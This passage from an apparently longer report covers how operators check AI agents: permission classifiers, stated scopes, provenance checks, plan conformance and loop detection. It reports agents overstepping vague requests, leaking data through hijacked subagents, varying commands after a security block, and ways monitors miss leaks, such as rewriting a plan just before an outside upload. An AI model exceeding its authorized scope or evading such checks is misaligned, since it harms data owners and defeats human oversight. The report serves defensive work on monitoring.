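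Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, checked the improvements by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates can't be compared with the 17% from March, because the attacks were deliberately malicious and the earlier cases were an agent's attempts to help. In another test, the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%.

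Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection against Claude models in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give a better idea of what a checker can add. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on.

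### When the request leaves out the rule

All of these checks depend on the request, and requests are often vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, its set of 128 requests for technical operations. The user's goal was always clear, but the request left something open, such as which items the agent should change or how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 81% of the agent's out-of-scope actions.

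The tiers caused some of these misses. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that record the system's state, which had the same effect. Of the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones and 31.9% of the legitimate ones, so users could not tell from a block whether the agent had overreached.

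Agents also add to the problem when they go ahead instead of asking, as they should. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied how clearly a request stated its aim and target, and found that agents crossed at least one boundary in 56–68% of runs. They were barely more cautious when there were signs that a mistake could do widespread damage.

A November study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains much of the poor result on AmPermBench. The researchers ran the 128 tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. They then resubmitted the same recorded actions, changing one condition at a time.

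Stronger checker models didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Extra information didn't help much either. Across ten model settings in a common test procedure, the miss rate was 58% with the usual information, 62% with tool results added, and 59% with each target's owner and status added too.

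The checker was missing the rules themselves, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but the benchmark's answer key permitted it to delete only the user's own files. Telling the checker that a file belongs to someone else doesn't help unless it has also been told that the agent may delete only the user's files.

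Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment, owner and software component. For the experiment files, the added sentence allowed the agent to delete only those in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to one component.

| Checker | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False positive rate, original request | False positive rate, scope stated |
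|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because the checkers' results can vary even when the actions are the same. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter threshold can't achieve. With the scope stated, tool results also became useful, cutting the miss rate in the common procedure from 9% to 2%. They helped most when an agent canceled a job by its number, since the number alone doesn't show whose job it is. This is an argument against Anthropic's practice of hiding tool results from the classifier. But hiding them protects the classifier from planted instructions, a risk Yang and colleagues didn't test.

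A checker may allow an action even after rating it as poorly authorized. When the scope was stated, Codex's checker gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It rated 30 of those as medium risk and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. An operator who wants the scope to be binding has to make sure a low risk rating can't override it.

The added sentence also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues gave it to the agents from the start, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished with the correct result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

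The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so these results show the value of a perfect scope. A real user might forget the rule that matters. Still, the vague requests were fairly easy to recognize. When a request named its target, at most 3% of runs produced an out-of-scope proposal, compared with 34–63% when it gave a range of the user's tickets. An operator could require a list of targets before any deletion and have the agent ask for one if it is missing.

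### Tracing each argument to its source

A checker can be more precise if it examines each part of a tool call separately. Provenance analysis, which database researchers have long used to trace where a piece of data came from, offers a way to do this. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a checker called ProvenanceGuard that tests each action that would change something in three steps:

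1. It checks whether the tool suits the task. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
2. It checks whether the arguments follow from the request or from earlier results. An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30, but $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
3. It checks whether the context supports only one action. If the user says "handle it" about a request for payment, the agent could pay, decline or ask, so paying fails. The language model doesn't learn which action the agent proposed, so that it can't simply find reasons for that choice.

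The central condition in the second step is:

∀(p, v) ∈ a, ∃e ∈ E(q, h): DerivedFrom(p, v, e)

Here a is the set of arguments, each with a name p and a value v. E(q, h) is the evidence in the user's request q and the history h of earlier tool calls and their results. The condition requires a piece of evidence e for every value. It doesn't apply to text the agent is supposed to write itself, such as the body of an email, so an agent could leak a secret in an email to a permitted recipient.

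She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with simply asking a language model whether an action was misaligned, averaging the results over 11 models. ProvenanceGuard cut the miss rate from 44.3% to 2.1% on 148 bad traces, mostly from vague requests, and from 32.4% to 18.7% on 62 bad traces from office tasks. It also interrupted 13% of the successful office tasks, compared with 31% for the simpler method. On 34 traces that people had judged fully aligned, it raised slightly more false alarms, but the sample is too small to settle whether the difference is real. All the traces were short, at about two steps each.

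In version D, the outside address isn't on the ticket, but it would still pass the second step if the agent found it in a customer's comment, because the comment is part of the history and counts as a source. ProvenanceGuard is meant to catch misunderstandings, not attacks. To use it against prompt injection, an operator would have to specify which sources can justify which arguments, for example by accepting a destination only if it comes from the ticket or a list of company systems.

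*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. It counts an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction rather than someone else's, causes no unauthorized or unwanted effects, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still meet this definition, so each reread in version B might pass.

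The DeAction checker quickly approves actions that clearly fit the task and examines the rest for planted instructions and likely consequences. In a test on 2,264 steps, the best version caught 76.8% of the misaligned ones with a precision of 89.9%. Two earlier methods caught nearly as many, but their precision was only 61% and 56%. Planted instructions were the easiest problem to find, and the agent's own mistakes were harder.

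The high precision depends on the test set, in which 44% of steps were misaligned. DeAction's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of aligned steps. If only one step in 1,000 were misaligned, its precision would be about 1%. Such low precision may be tolerable because DeAction explains why it flagged a step and lets the agent try again. In live tests on three agents, it cut the success rate of attacks from 32–60% to 2–6%, while success on ordinary tasks changed little. Some of its errors came from judging relevance to the task too narrowly, and a checker with that fault will tend to flag unfamiliar but legitimate work.

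### Permission that exists only in a sentence

A language model can read a permission written in ordinary prose, but a conventional program usually can't. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies behind agents deposit money and promise that their agents will not break certain rules. If the trace of an agent's actions proves that it broke a rule, the user gets paid. A program checks the trace, so that the same evidence always leads to the same verdict.

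In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and included her address. The agent did as he asked, and the program reported a violation because the address wasn't on its list of permitted recipients. The user had given permission, but only in a sentence that the program couldn't interpret.

Hua and colleagues found 22 false alarms in 298 runs without a violation. Unstructured information of this kind caused 15 of them, and ambiguous rules caused the other seven. Missing records also hid real violations. The program initially detected 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. The researchers then changed two of their three test environments to record things like the user's approval as separate data, and detection rose to 79.8%. In simulated customer service, the environment closest to the support agent's work, detection rose from 16–19% to 58–63%.

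False alarms rose from 20 to 22, but 16 of the 22 occurred in the environment the researchers left unchanged, which includes the hotel email. The study is therefore good evidence that structured permissions help a program find violations, but weaker evidence that they prevent false alarms. The hotel example suggests they would.

An approval in this system covers one exact call, so a different recipient or a changed message needs a new approval. That works for a single email, but approving 12,400 customer records one at a time would be impractical. For the migration, the structured record would have to contain the list of customers and the permitted destination.

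### Tasks that change and work that moves between agents

A task can change after the ticket is written. Halfway through the migration, the requester may ask the agent to include closed accounts, and a checker that has only the original ticket will flag the extra work. The simplest solution is to treat the new message as part of the declared intent if its sender is authorized to change the task. Claude Code's classifier can do this because it receives the user's messages throughout the session.

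The agent may also discover the change itself, for example by finding that 200 of the customers are in an older database that the ticket doesn't mention. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users can't specify every permission in advance because new subgoals arise during the work. That is a good reason to let people amend a scope, but not to let the agent extend it alone. The agent can copy the other 12,200 customers while it waits for an answer about the 200.

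Permissions that last too long cause the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues describe how users click "always allow" until an agent is allowed to do far more than any one task requires, and nothing later narrows those permissions. Permissions tied to a ticket can expire when the ticket closes.

Subagents make it harder to see who asked for what. When the main agent delegates part of a job, the subagent sees its instruction where a user's request would normally be. Suppose the main agent in version D decides that the migration needs an off-site backup and tells a subagent to copy 300 records to an outside address. A checker that watches only the subagent will find that it did what the request said.

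Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the main agent issues it, while it is still recognizable as the agent's own choice, and can block it then. When the subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews its actions, in case something the subagent read hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results, and the warning can come too late to prevent a leak. Another precaution would be to attach the original ticket to every subtask, so that a subagent can never have a wider scope than the agent that created it.

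### When the stated purpose is false

Comparing an agent's actions with a request doesn't protect against a requester who lies about the purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were state-sponsored had used Claude Code against about thirty organizations. They told the model it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Each task was consistent with the stated purpose.

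*Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, shows how much a checker can depend on the user's message. When that message contained the instruction for a tool call, auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented. Allowing the call is usually what an honest user wants, but the classifier can't tell from the message whether the user is honest.

The operator needs evidence from someone other than the requester. A genuine security test, for example, has a client who can confirm it, a list of systems and agreed dates. A thief with access to the ticket system in version C could file a ticket for a "migration" to the outside address, and every read and copy would then match it. Requiring a second person to approve any new destination would make this much harder. Anthropic's refusal to approve exfiltration in auto mode is another defense, because it applies whatever reason the user gives.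 Neither measure would necessarily catch an operation divided into harmless-looking tasks, which an investigator may recognize only by looking at several sessions together.

### Inferring the scope or writing it down

Wang and colleagues think that people should state what an agent may do instead of leaving a model to infer it. A model has to guess at facts that the request omits, such as whether a database is shared, and an attacker may be able to manipulate its judgment. A program can check a rule like "read only files in this folder" without guessing. They examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 accepted written rules. By their count, none checked each action against the user's request.

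That count is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which Anthropic had described in March and which does roughly this. Auto mode has since become the default on several Claude Code plans, so industry practice now supports the argument less than it seemed to in April. The point about missing facts is better supported, since Yang and colleagues found that stronger models couldn't make up for rules nobody had stated.

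But people don't always write useful rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten that a model referred to them, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

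The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group that had help from a model. The difference between the rule writers and the group with model help was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The result was weak mainly because the rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later, and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

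The rules were also very broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass they hadn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both. Yan also counted an action as overreach even if the participant approved it, though in ordinary use an approval would extend the scope. The study is better evidence against rules for whole categories of action than against a scope written for a particular job.

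Experienced users write broad rules too. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything.

Combining the two methods seems more promising. A model could draft a scope from the ticket, the person responsible could correct it, and a program could enforce the exact parts, such as the list of customers. The model would then judge only what the program can't, such as whether an unlisted step is a normal part of a migration. The drafts would need careful review, since one automatic rule-writing tool that Wang and colleagues cite missed nearly 30% of the necessary rules. If a draft for the migration omitted the line about destinations, the 300 copies in version D wouldn't break any written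 rule.

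## Comparing the agent's plan with what it did

Before they start work, many agents write a plan listing the steps they say they will take. For the migration in version A, the plan might be to read the ticket, export the customers' records, convert them to the new system's format, load them and verify the result. The plan is usually more detailed than the ticket. The operator also has it when the agent is doing a job for the first time and there is no history from which to build a baseline.

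But the agent writes the plan, so the plan can't authorize anything. The operator needs to compare the plan with the request, and then the agent's actions with the plan.

| | The agent follows its plan | The agent departs from its plan |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan fits the ticket** | It moves the 12,400 customers | It repeats a failed export, or it copies 300 records to an outside address |
| **The plan exceeds the ticket** | It plans an outside backup of 300 records and makes it | It plans an outside backup but drops the idea |

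A departure from a good plan doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong, because an agent departs from its plan both when it repeats a failed export and when it leaks 300 records. An agent that planned the outside backup and then made it followed its plan, so only comparing the plan with the ticket would reveal the problem. The operator checks the plan against the authorization scope, as with a single tool call, but can do so before the agent has touched any data.

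### Matching planned steps with logged ones

Companies were comparing plans with records long before they had agents. Process mining uses the records that computer systems keep to study how business processes, such as filling an order, run in practice. One branch, conformance checking, compares those records with a model of how the process should run. Its leading technique is alignment. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a search for the permitted sequence of steps closest to the recorded one.

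An alignment matches each logged step to a planned step where possible. An unmatched logged step is an extra step, and an unmatched planned step is a missing one. Only extra and missing steps add a penalty, and the algorithm looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty.

Suppose the agent's plan for the migration has five steps, and its log has seven:

| Planned step | Logged step | Cost |
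|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Read ticket | 0 |
| Export | Export | 0 |
| None | Export again | 1 |
| Transform | Transform | 0 |
| None | Upload to an outside address | 1 |
| Load | Load | 0 |
| Verify | Verify | 0 |

The fitness of the log is a score between 0 and 1:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost of the worst case)

In the worst case nothing matches, so all five planned steps are missing and all seven logged steps are extra, for a total of 12 mismatches. The fitness is therefore 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. The harmless retry lowers it by as much as the upload does. If the agent had exported the records three times and uploaded nothing, the fitness would be the same.

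If the penalty for an outside upload is 10 instead of 1, the total penalty is 11 for the best alignment and 21 for the worst case, so fitness falls to 1 − 11/21, or 0.48. The log with two extra exports still scores 0.83. The operator therefore has to weight deviations by their consequences, such as whether data leaves the company and whether anyone can undo the action.

*Measuring Privacy Compliance with Process Specifications* (Banescu and Zannone, 2011) makes the same criticism of the conformance measures of its time. They usually counted every deviation equally, so they couldn't measure how serious a privacy violation was. *Measuring Privacy Compliance Using Fitness Metrics* (Banescu, Petković and Zannone, 2012) presents a method that distinguishes between inserted, omitted, replaced and reordered steps. Replacement is a useful category for agents. If the agent loads the records into an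 outside system instead of the new customer system, a simple alignment records one extra step and one missing step, although together they amount to a leak.

Even a weighted score can hide a leak in a long job. Suppose the plan lists a read and a write for each of 12,000 customers, and the agent does all of them but also makes 300 outside copies. If each copy has a weight of 10, the fitness is 1 − 3,000/51,000, or 0.94. An operator who reviewed only logs below 0.9 would miss it, so it makes sense to check the most serious single deviation as well as the score.

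Some deviations are improvements. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) points out that conformance checking can uncover good practices that nobody thought of when designing the process. For example, an agent that planned to verify all customers at the end but instead verifies each batch as it goes has departed from its plan and probably done a better job.

The finished work often doesn't show that an agent deviated from its plan. *AgentLTL* (2026), which adapts conformance checking to agents, describes two runs in which an agent gave the same answer to a question about code, although in one run it retrieved nothing before answering. Likewise, the new customer system would look the same after versions A and D.

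### Auditing a declared purpose

A hospital can allow doctors to read records for treatment, but this doesn't stop a doctor from using the records for something else afterwards. In *Purpose Control* (2011), Petković, Prandi and Zannone proposed checking the purpose against the log. The hospital links each purpose to a model of the process that serves it, and each log entry names the purpose, the task and the case, such as one patient's course of treatment. A program then checks whether the entries for each case could have come from that process.

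In the paper's example, a patient, Jane, has not agreed to the use of her data for research. Her treatment produces 16 log entries. A general practitioner examines her, cannot diagnose her and refers her to Bob, a cardiologist, who orders a scan. Bob diagnoses her, and the general practitioner prescribes treatment and discharges her. The program replays the entries one at a time, tracking every point the process could have reached. It finds a valid path through all 16.

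Later, Bob looks for candidates for a clinical trial. He opens Jane's record again and gives treatment as the reason, because the system would otherwise show him only patients who had agreed to research. He is allowed to open records for treatment, so access control permits it. But his new case contains only one entry, a cardiologist reading a record without a referral. The treatment process can't begin that way, so the program reports a violation.

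Unlike explanation-based auditing, which looks for a reason for each access, purpose control examines the whole sequence, so a false purpose is harder to give. Bob can't easily fake a course of treatment, because other people have to carry out some of the steps. He could attach his access to Jane's earlier case, but it would pass only if he read her record when the process expected a cardiologist to.

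An agent can fake a process much more easily. The same agent may read the ticket, export the records, load them and verify the result, so a hijacked agent could log every expected step without help. The operator can restore some of the protection by taking evidence from other systems, such as the new customer system's count of the records it received.

Petković and colleagues proved that their program accepts a log exactly when the process model could have produced it. They gave no error rates from a working hospital and acknowledged that real logs have gaps. A doctor may discuss a patient by phone, which leaves no entry, or skip steps in an emergency. Because log entries are more detailed than process models, the program also accepts any action within a task that is under way, so they recommend combining it with ordinary access control.

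Purpose control also needs a process model, which a hospital has for treatment but a company won't have for its first migration. The agent's plan can serve as the model if the agent follows its plans closely enough for a departure to be informative.

### How often agents carry out their plans

The evidence suggests that agents often don't do what they planned. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three open-weight models in September on simulated household tasks, web browsing and software repair. Each model wrote a plan, and an ordinary agent program then did the task with the plan in its prompt. A run counted as following the plan if the agent did all the checkable steps in order, even if it took other actions in between.

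| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs that followed the plan |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Simulated household tasks | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | Web browsing | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 12–25% |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 42–68% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but this omits the lowest result, 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repair. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed 37% of its plans with four or five steps, 10% of those with six or seven, and about 1% of those with eight to ten.

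These percentages are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an action carries out a planned step. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs had an agreement score of only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Stronger models might also follow their plans more closely than these three did.

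A run could depart from its plan and still succeed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 48% of the household tasks but followed its plan in only 27% of runs, so at least 21% of runs succeeded without following it.

An alarm on every departure would therefore be nearly useless. If 73% of legitimate runs depart from their plans, as DeepSeek's did, an alarm raises the odds that a run involves misbehavior by a factor of only 1/0.73, or about 1.4, even if it catches every case. The simple volume alarm in the invented example of 100,000 sessions raised those odds by a factor of about 50. The study's own check can miss misbehavior because it ignores extra actions. An agent that completed all five steps of the migration and also uploaded the records would count as having followed its plan.

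Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measure different kinds of departure from the plan separately. They examined 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software using a plan from the developers. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. One score is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, and another is the share that first appear in the right order. The third is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases, planned or not. The overall score is the cube root of the product of all three.

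For the seven-step log of the migration, the first two scores are 1 and the third is 5/6, because the upload is a sixth kind of phase. The overall score is about 0.94. The repeated export doesn't lower the score, which is an improvement on the unweighted alignment. But 300 uploads would lower it no more than one does, a harmless summary of the work would lower it as much as the upload, and a runaway loop of planned steps would get a perfect score.

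The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually followed the phases in order but added others, while GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug and seemed to adapt to the difficulty of the problem. Removing the plan lowered the success rate, but a poor plan did more harm. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results, so an operator can get some extra compliance by reminding the agent of it.

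### Enforcing a plan

A stronger measure is to check the plan before the agent starts and then each call as it works. In November, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) described a system that does both. A language model turns a company's written policies into logical rules, which people check and correct. One airline rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger has not flown any part of it.

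SOTERIA's agent writes its plan as a kind of flowchart in a programming language. A program then tries to prove that every path through the flowchart obeys the rules, that every call meets its tool's requirements and that the agent can't get stuck. If the plan is to look up a reservation and cancel it without checking for flights already taken, the program rejects the plan and shows the agent which rule it broke. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the same rules and blocks any that break them. The agent then uses the plan to find another way forward.

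He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four models. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | Tasks completed without SOTERIA | Completed without SOTERIA and without a violation | Completed with SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Work on files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

SOTERIA had no violations with any model. On average, it completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. But on the file and document tasks, Opus completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA than with no checks, because many of its successes without checks had broken a rule.

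The monitor prevented most of the violations. On the airline tasks, agents with unverified plans committed 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with Gemini 3 Flash. Verified plans, built from reusable parts, lowered these only to 12 and 22. Adding the monitor brought both to zero. This fits the finding that agents often don't follow their plans, since proving a plan safe doesn't help much if the agent does something else.

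The perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor blocks exactly what the researchers counted as violations, and they corrected and added rules while checking the results. A leak that no rule covers would get past the monitor without being counted as a violation.

An operator can also enforce a record of what remains to be done. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had agents manage procurement projects in which the user asked for steps out of order, canceled some and mentioned others that were already finished. A language model turned the user's instructions into a record that marked each step as to do, blocked, done or canceled. The September study then varied how the agent used this information. With Qwen3-235B, and no reasoning before each turn, the share of projects without any mistake was:

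- 38% when the agent had only the conversation
- 55% when it also had an accurate checklist
- 84% when it received an instruction each turn, such as "blocked" or "already done"
- 98% when a program also refused actions that contradicted the record

In one project, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to repeat it. The agent repeated it even when the checklist it could see marked the step as done. When the agent reasoned before each turn, the differences between methods shrank, and the last two no longer differed significantly.

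The record marked a step as done only when the agent produced a valid receipt for it, not when the agent merely said it had finished. Likewise, an operator comparing a plan with a trace should count the migration's "verify" step as done only if the log contains the check and its result.

### What enforcement costs

Enforcement helps when a program can reliably tell what is allowed. In the procurement projects, records showed whether a step was finished. On PM-Bench, another benchmark, the agent had to recognize from ordinary text when it was time to act. Zhang and colleagues found that enforcing a model's judgment about the timing made a smaller agent do worse than it did with the conversation alone.

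SOTERIA normally lets the agent depart from its plan if it breaks no rule, but a strict mode permits only planned steps. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode can block the lookup, even though the user asked for it and it changes nothing. Strict mode can allow the agent to retry a failed call, such as an export. But SOTERIA rejects plans that return to an earlier step, which makes it awkward to plan work such as "correct the errors and verify again until none remain".

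Strict enforcement therefore works poorly for jobs where the agent may find something unexpected. In the earlier example of 200 customers found in an older database, an agent that could do only what it planned would have to leave them out or stop. That restriction might be acceptable for a bank transfer, where most steps are predictable and an unplanned one could be expensive. For most other work, it seems better to enforce the limits that matter, such as those on destinations and deletions, and let the agent revise the rest of its plan.

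### Recording and approving a revised plan

If the agent can rewrite its plan freely, comparing its actions with the plan becomes pointless. It could add the outside upload to the plan a second before starting the upload, and the log would then match the plan. The operator should keep every version of the plan somewhere the agent can't edit, and compare each action with the version that applied at the time.

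For the customers in the older database, the record of a revision might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Time of the proposal | 02:14 |
| Change | Read 200 of the listed customers from the older database |
| Reason, with evidence | The main database returned no record for them |
| What stays the same | The customer list and the destination |
| Approval | By the ticket's author, at 08:30 |
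| Work in the meantime | Copying the other 12,200 customers |

The evidence should be a tool result that the operator can check, since the agent's explanation may be wrong. Recording each revision as a specific change also helps. Zhang and colleagues allow three kinds: canceling a step, replacing the steps that must come before it, and removing one of those requirements. A reviewer can judge such a change much faster than a complete new plan in which one line is different.

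Some revisions, such as retrying an export or changing the batch size, stay within the ticket and don't need a person's approval. A program can record them and let the agent continue. A new data source may need the requester's approval, and a new destination may need approval from both the requester and a second person. Whoever approves a revision should compare the whole revised plan with the ticket, because several small changes can add up to a different job.

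### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

People seem to review plans more critically than individual permission requests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

A plan gives the reviewer more context than separate requests do. An export and an upload may each look routine on their own, but a reviewer who sees both next to the ticket can ask why the records are going outside the company. The reviewer also makes one decision about a plan, instead of perhaps a hundred about single requests. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

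The rejection figures don't prove that people catch more misbehavior in plans. A user may reject a plan because it would produce the wrong design, not because it includes something unauthorized. Anthropic thinks most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which would partly explain a low rejection rate even if reviewers were careful. The rates are also per decision, so a session with 13 permission requests would average 0.39 rejections, the same as a single plan. Better evidence would come from planting the same unauthorized step in plans and in single requests and counting how often people notice it.

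A reviewer's opinion of a plan may not predict how well the work will go. When Oota and colleagues had a language model rate plans for household tasks, the ratings had almost no correlation with success (at most 0.18). Human reviewers might do better, and checking whether a plan stays within the ticket is easier than predicting whether it will work. But approving a plan gives little protection if the agent ignores it, so the operator still has to check what the agent did.

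### Plans that are vague or incomplete

If the plan is only "migrate the customers and deal with any problems", almost any action could count as dealing with a problem, so a lenient checker would give the log in version D a perfect score. Before approving a plan, the operator can test it by adding a forbidden step, such as an outside upload, to an imaginary log. If the checker still accepts the log, the plan is too vague.

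Adding detail to the plan doesn't always help, because agents rarely follow long plans exactly and each small departure creates another alert. The plan should be exact about the customers, the destination, anything the agent will delete, and how the agent will know it has finished. It can leave the order of the exports and the batch size open.

A detailed plan can also leave out something important. If the plan never mentions verification, an agent that skips verification has still followed it. Only comparing the plan with the request or a standing rule can reveal the omission. SOTERIA can check a plan against written rules. One of its rules for file work requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and a plan without that step fails the check before the work begins.

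A planned step can also hide an unplanned data transfer. Suppose the tool that loads records into the new customer system also sends a copy of each one to an outside analytics company. The log shows all five planned steps as completed, so the fitness is 1. The operator needs a record of where the tool sent data to find the copies, and neither the plan nor the list of tool calls contains one.

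## Telling a large job from a loop or a data leak

The support agent makes 12,000 reads in all four versions of the night, so the operator can't tell them apart by volume. The operator can tell version B's loop from the migration by measuring progress, but needs a record of where the data went to find the leaks in versions C and D.

### Measuring progress

The simplest measure of progress is the share of calls that touch something new:

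novelty ratio = different records read / total reads

In version A, the migration, the agent reads 12,000 different records in 12,000 reads, so the ratio of different records to total reads is 1. In version B, the loop, it reads only 40 different records in 12,000 reads, a ratio of about 0.003. The ratio on an ordinary day is close to 1, so the loop stands out from both normal work and the migration. The ratio doesn't help with version C, because it is also 1 if the agent steals each customer's record once.

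A ratio calculated over the whole session changes slowly. Suppose the migration goes well for 10,000 reads and then the agent gets stuck on one record for the next 2,000. The session's ratio is still 0.83, but the ratio over the last 500 reads is 0.002, so the operator should also calculate it over recent calls.

A second measure counts repeated states. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, call a step a loop if the agent makes the same tool call as before and gets the same result. Writing a for the call and o for the result, step t is a repeat if

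(a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i) for some earlier step i

In one study, runs with at least one repeat failed 59.5% of the time, averaged over six models, compared with 33.4% for runs without one. About 40% of runs with a repeat still succeeded, so a single repeat is weak evidence that an agent is stuck.

Many loop detectors look only at recent calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short code and looks for matches among the last 20 calls. It needs at most three repetitions to catch an agent that keeps trying to read a missing file. But if the agent in version B works through its 40 customers in order and then starts again, identical calls are 40 apart, so this detector would never find a match. The rule in OpenHands, another coding agent, would also miss this loop because it requires four identical results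 in a row. Comparing each call with all earlier calls in the session would catch the first reread at call 41.

Large jobs also make loops more likely. When an agent's history grows too long, its software usually replaces the older part with a summary, and the agent may lose track of what it has done. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. Summarizing began at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), a much tighter limit than most deployed agents have, but Google's far stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro also looped 2.9 times as often when its history was compressed. So an operator who finds the migration healthy at midnight can't assume it will stay healthy until morning.

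The operator can also measure output per unit of cost, such as customers moved per dollar, and how much work remains before a stated end. For example, the migration has moved 12,000 customers and has 400 to go. The count should come from the new customer system, not from the agent. These two measures suit jobs with countable results, but an agent hunting for an obscure bug may legitimately work for hours without finding anything.

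### Repeats that are not loops

Counting identical calls produces false alarms in at least three common situations:

- **Polling:** An agent waiting for an export to finish may ask for its status every minute. If the answer is "40% complete" and then "45% complete", Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't count a repeat. If the answer is "running" each time, it does, although the agent is behaving sensibly.
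- **Retries:** A database may time out twice and work on the third attempt.
- **Rereading after a change:** A coding agent runs the same tests after each edit. It may get "3 tests failed" twice even though the code is different.

The operator can set a maximum wait for polling and a limit on retries. For rereading, the detector can discard its record of an earlier call once the agent has changed something that could affect that call's result.

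Comparing results can also miss a real loop, because no two results are identical if each includes the current time. An agent can also vary its arguments slightly, as Codex did when it kept changing its download commands after Sophos's software blocked them.

The security company Mandiant (2026) documented a loop that Churchill (2026) recounts in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial company's agent was reconciling its ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value and its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. If each attempted correction differed a little, a search for identical calls would have missed the loop, but the number of ledger entries reconciled per dollar would have fallen to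 almost zero.

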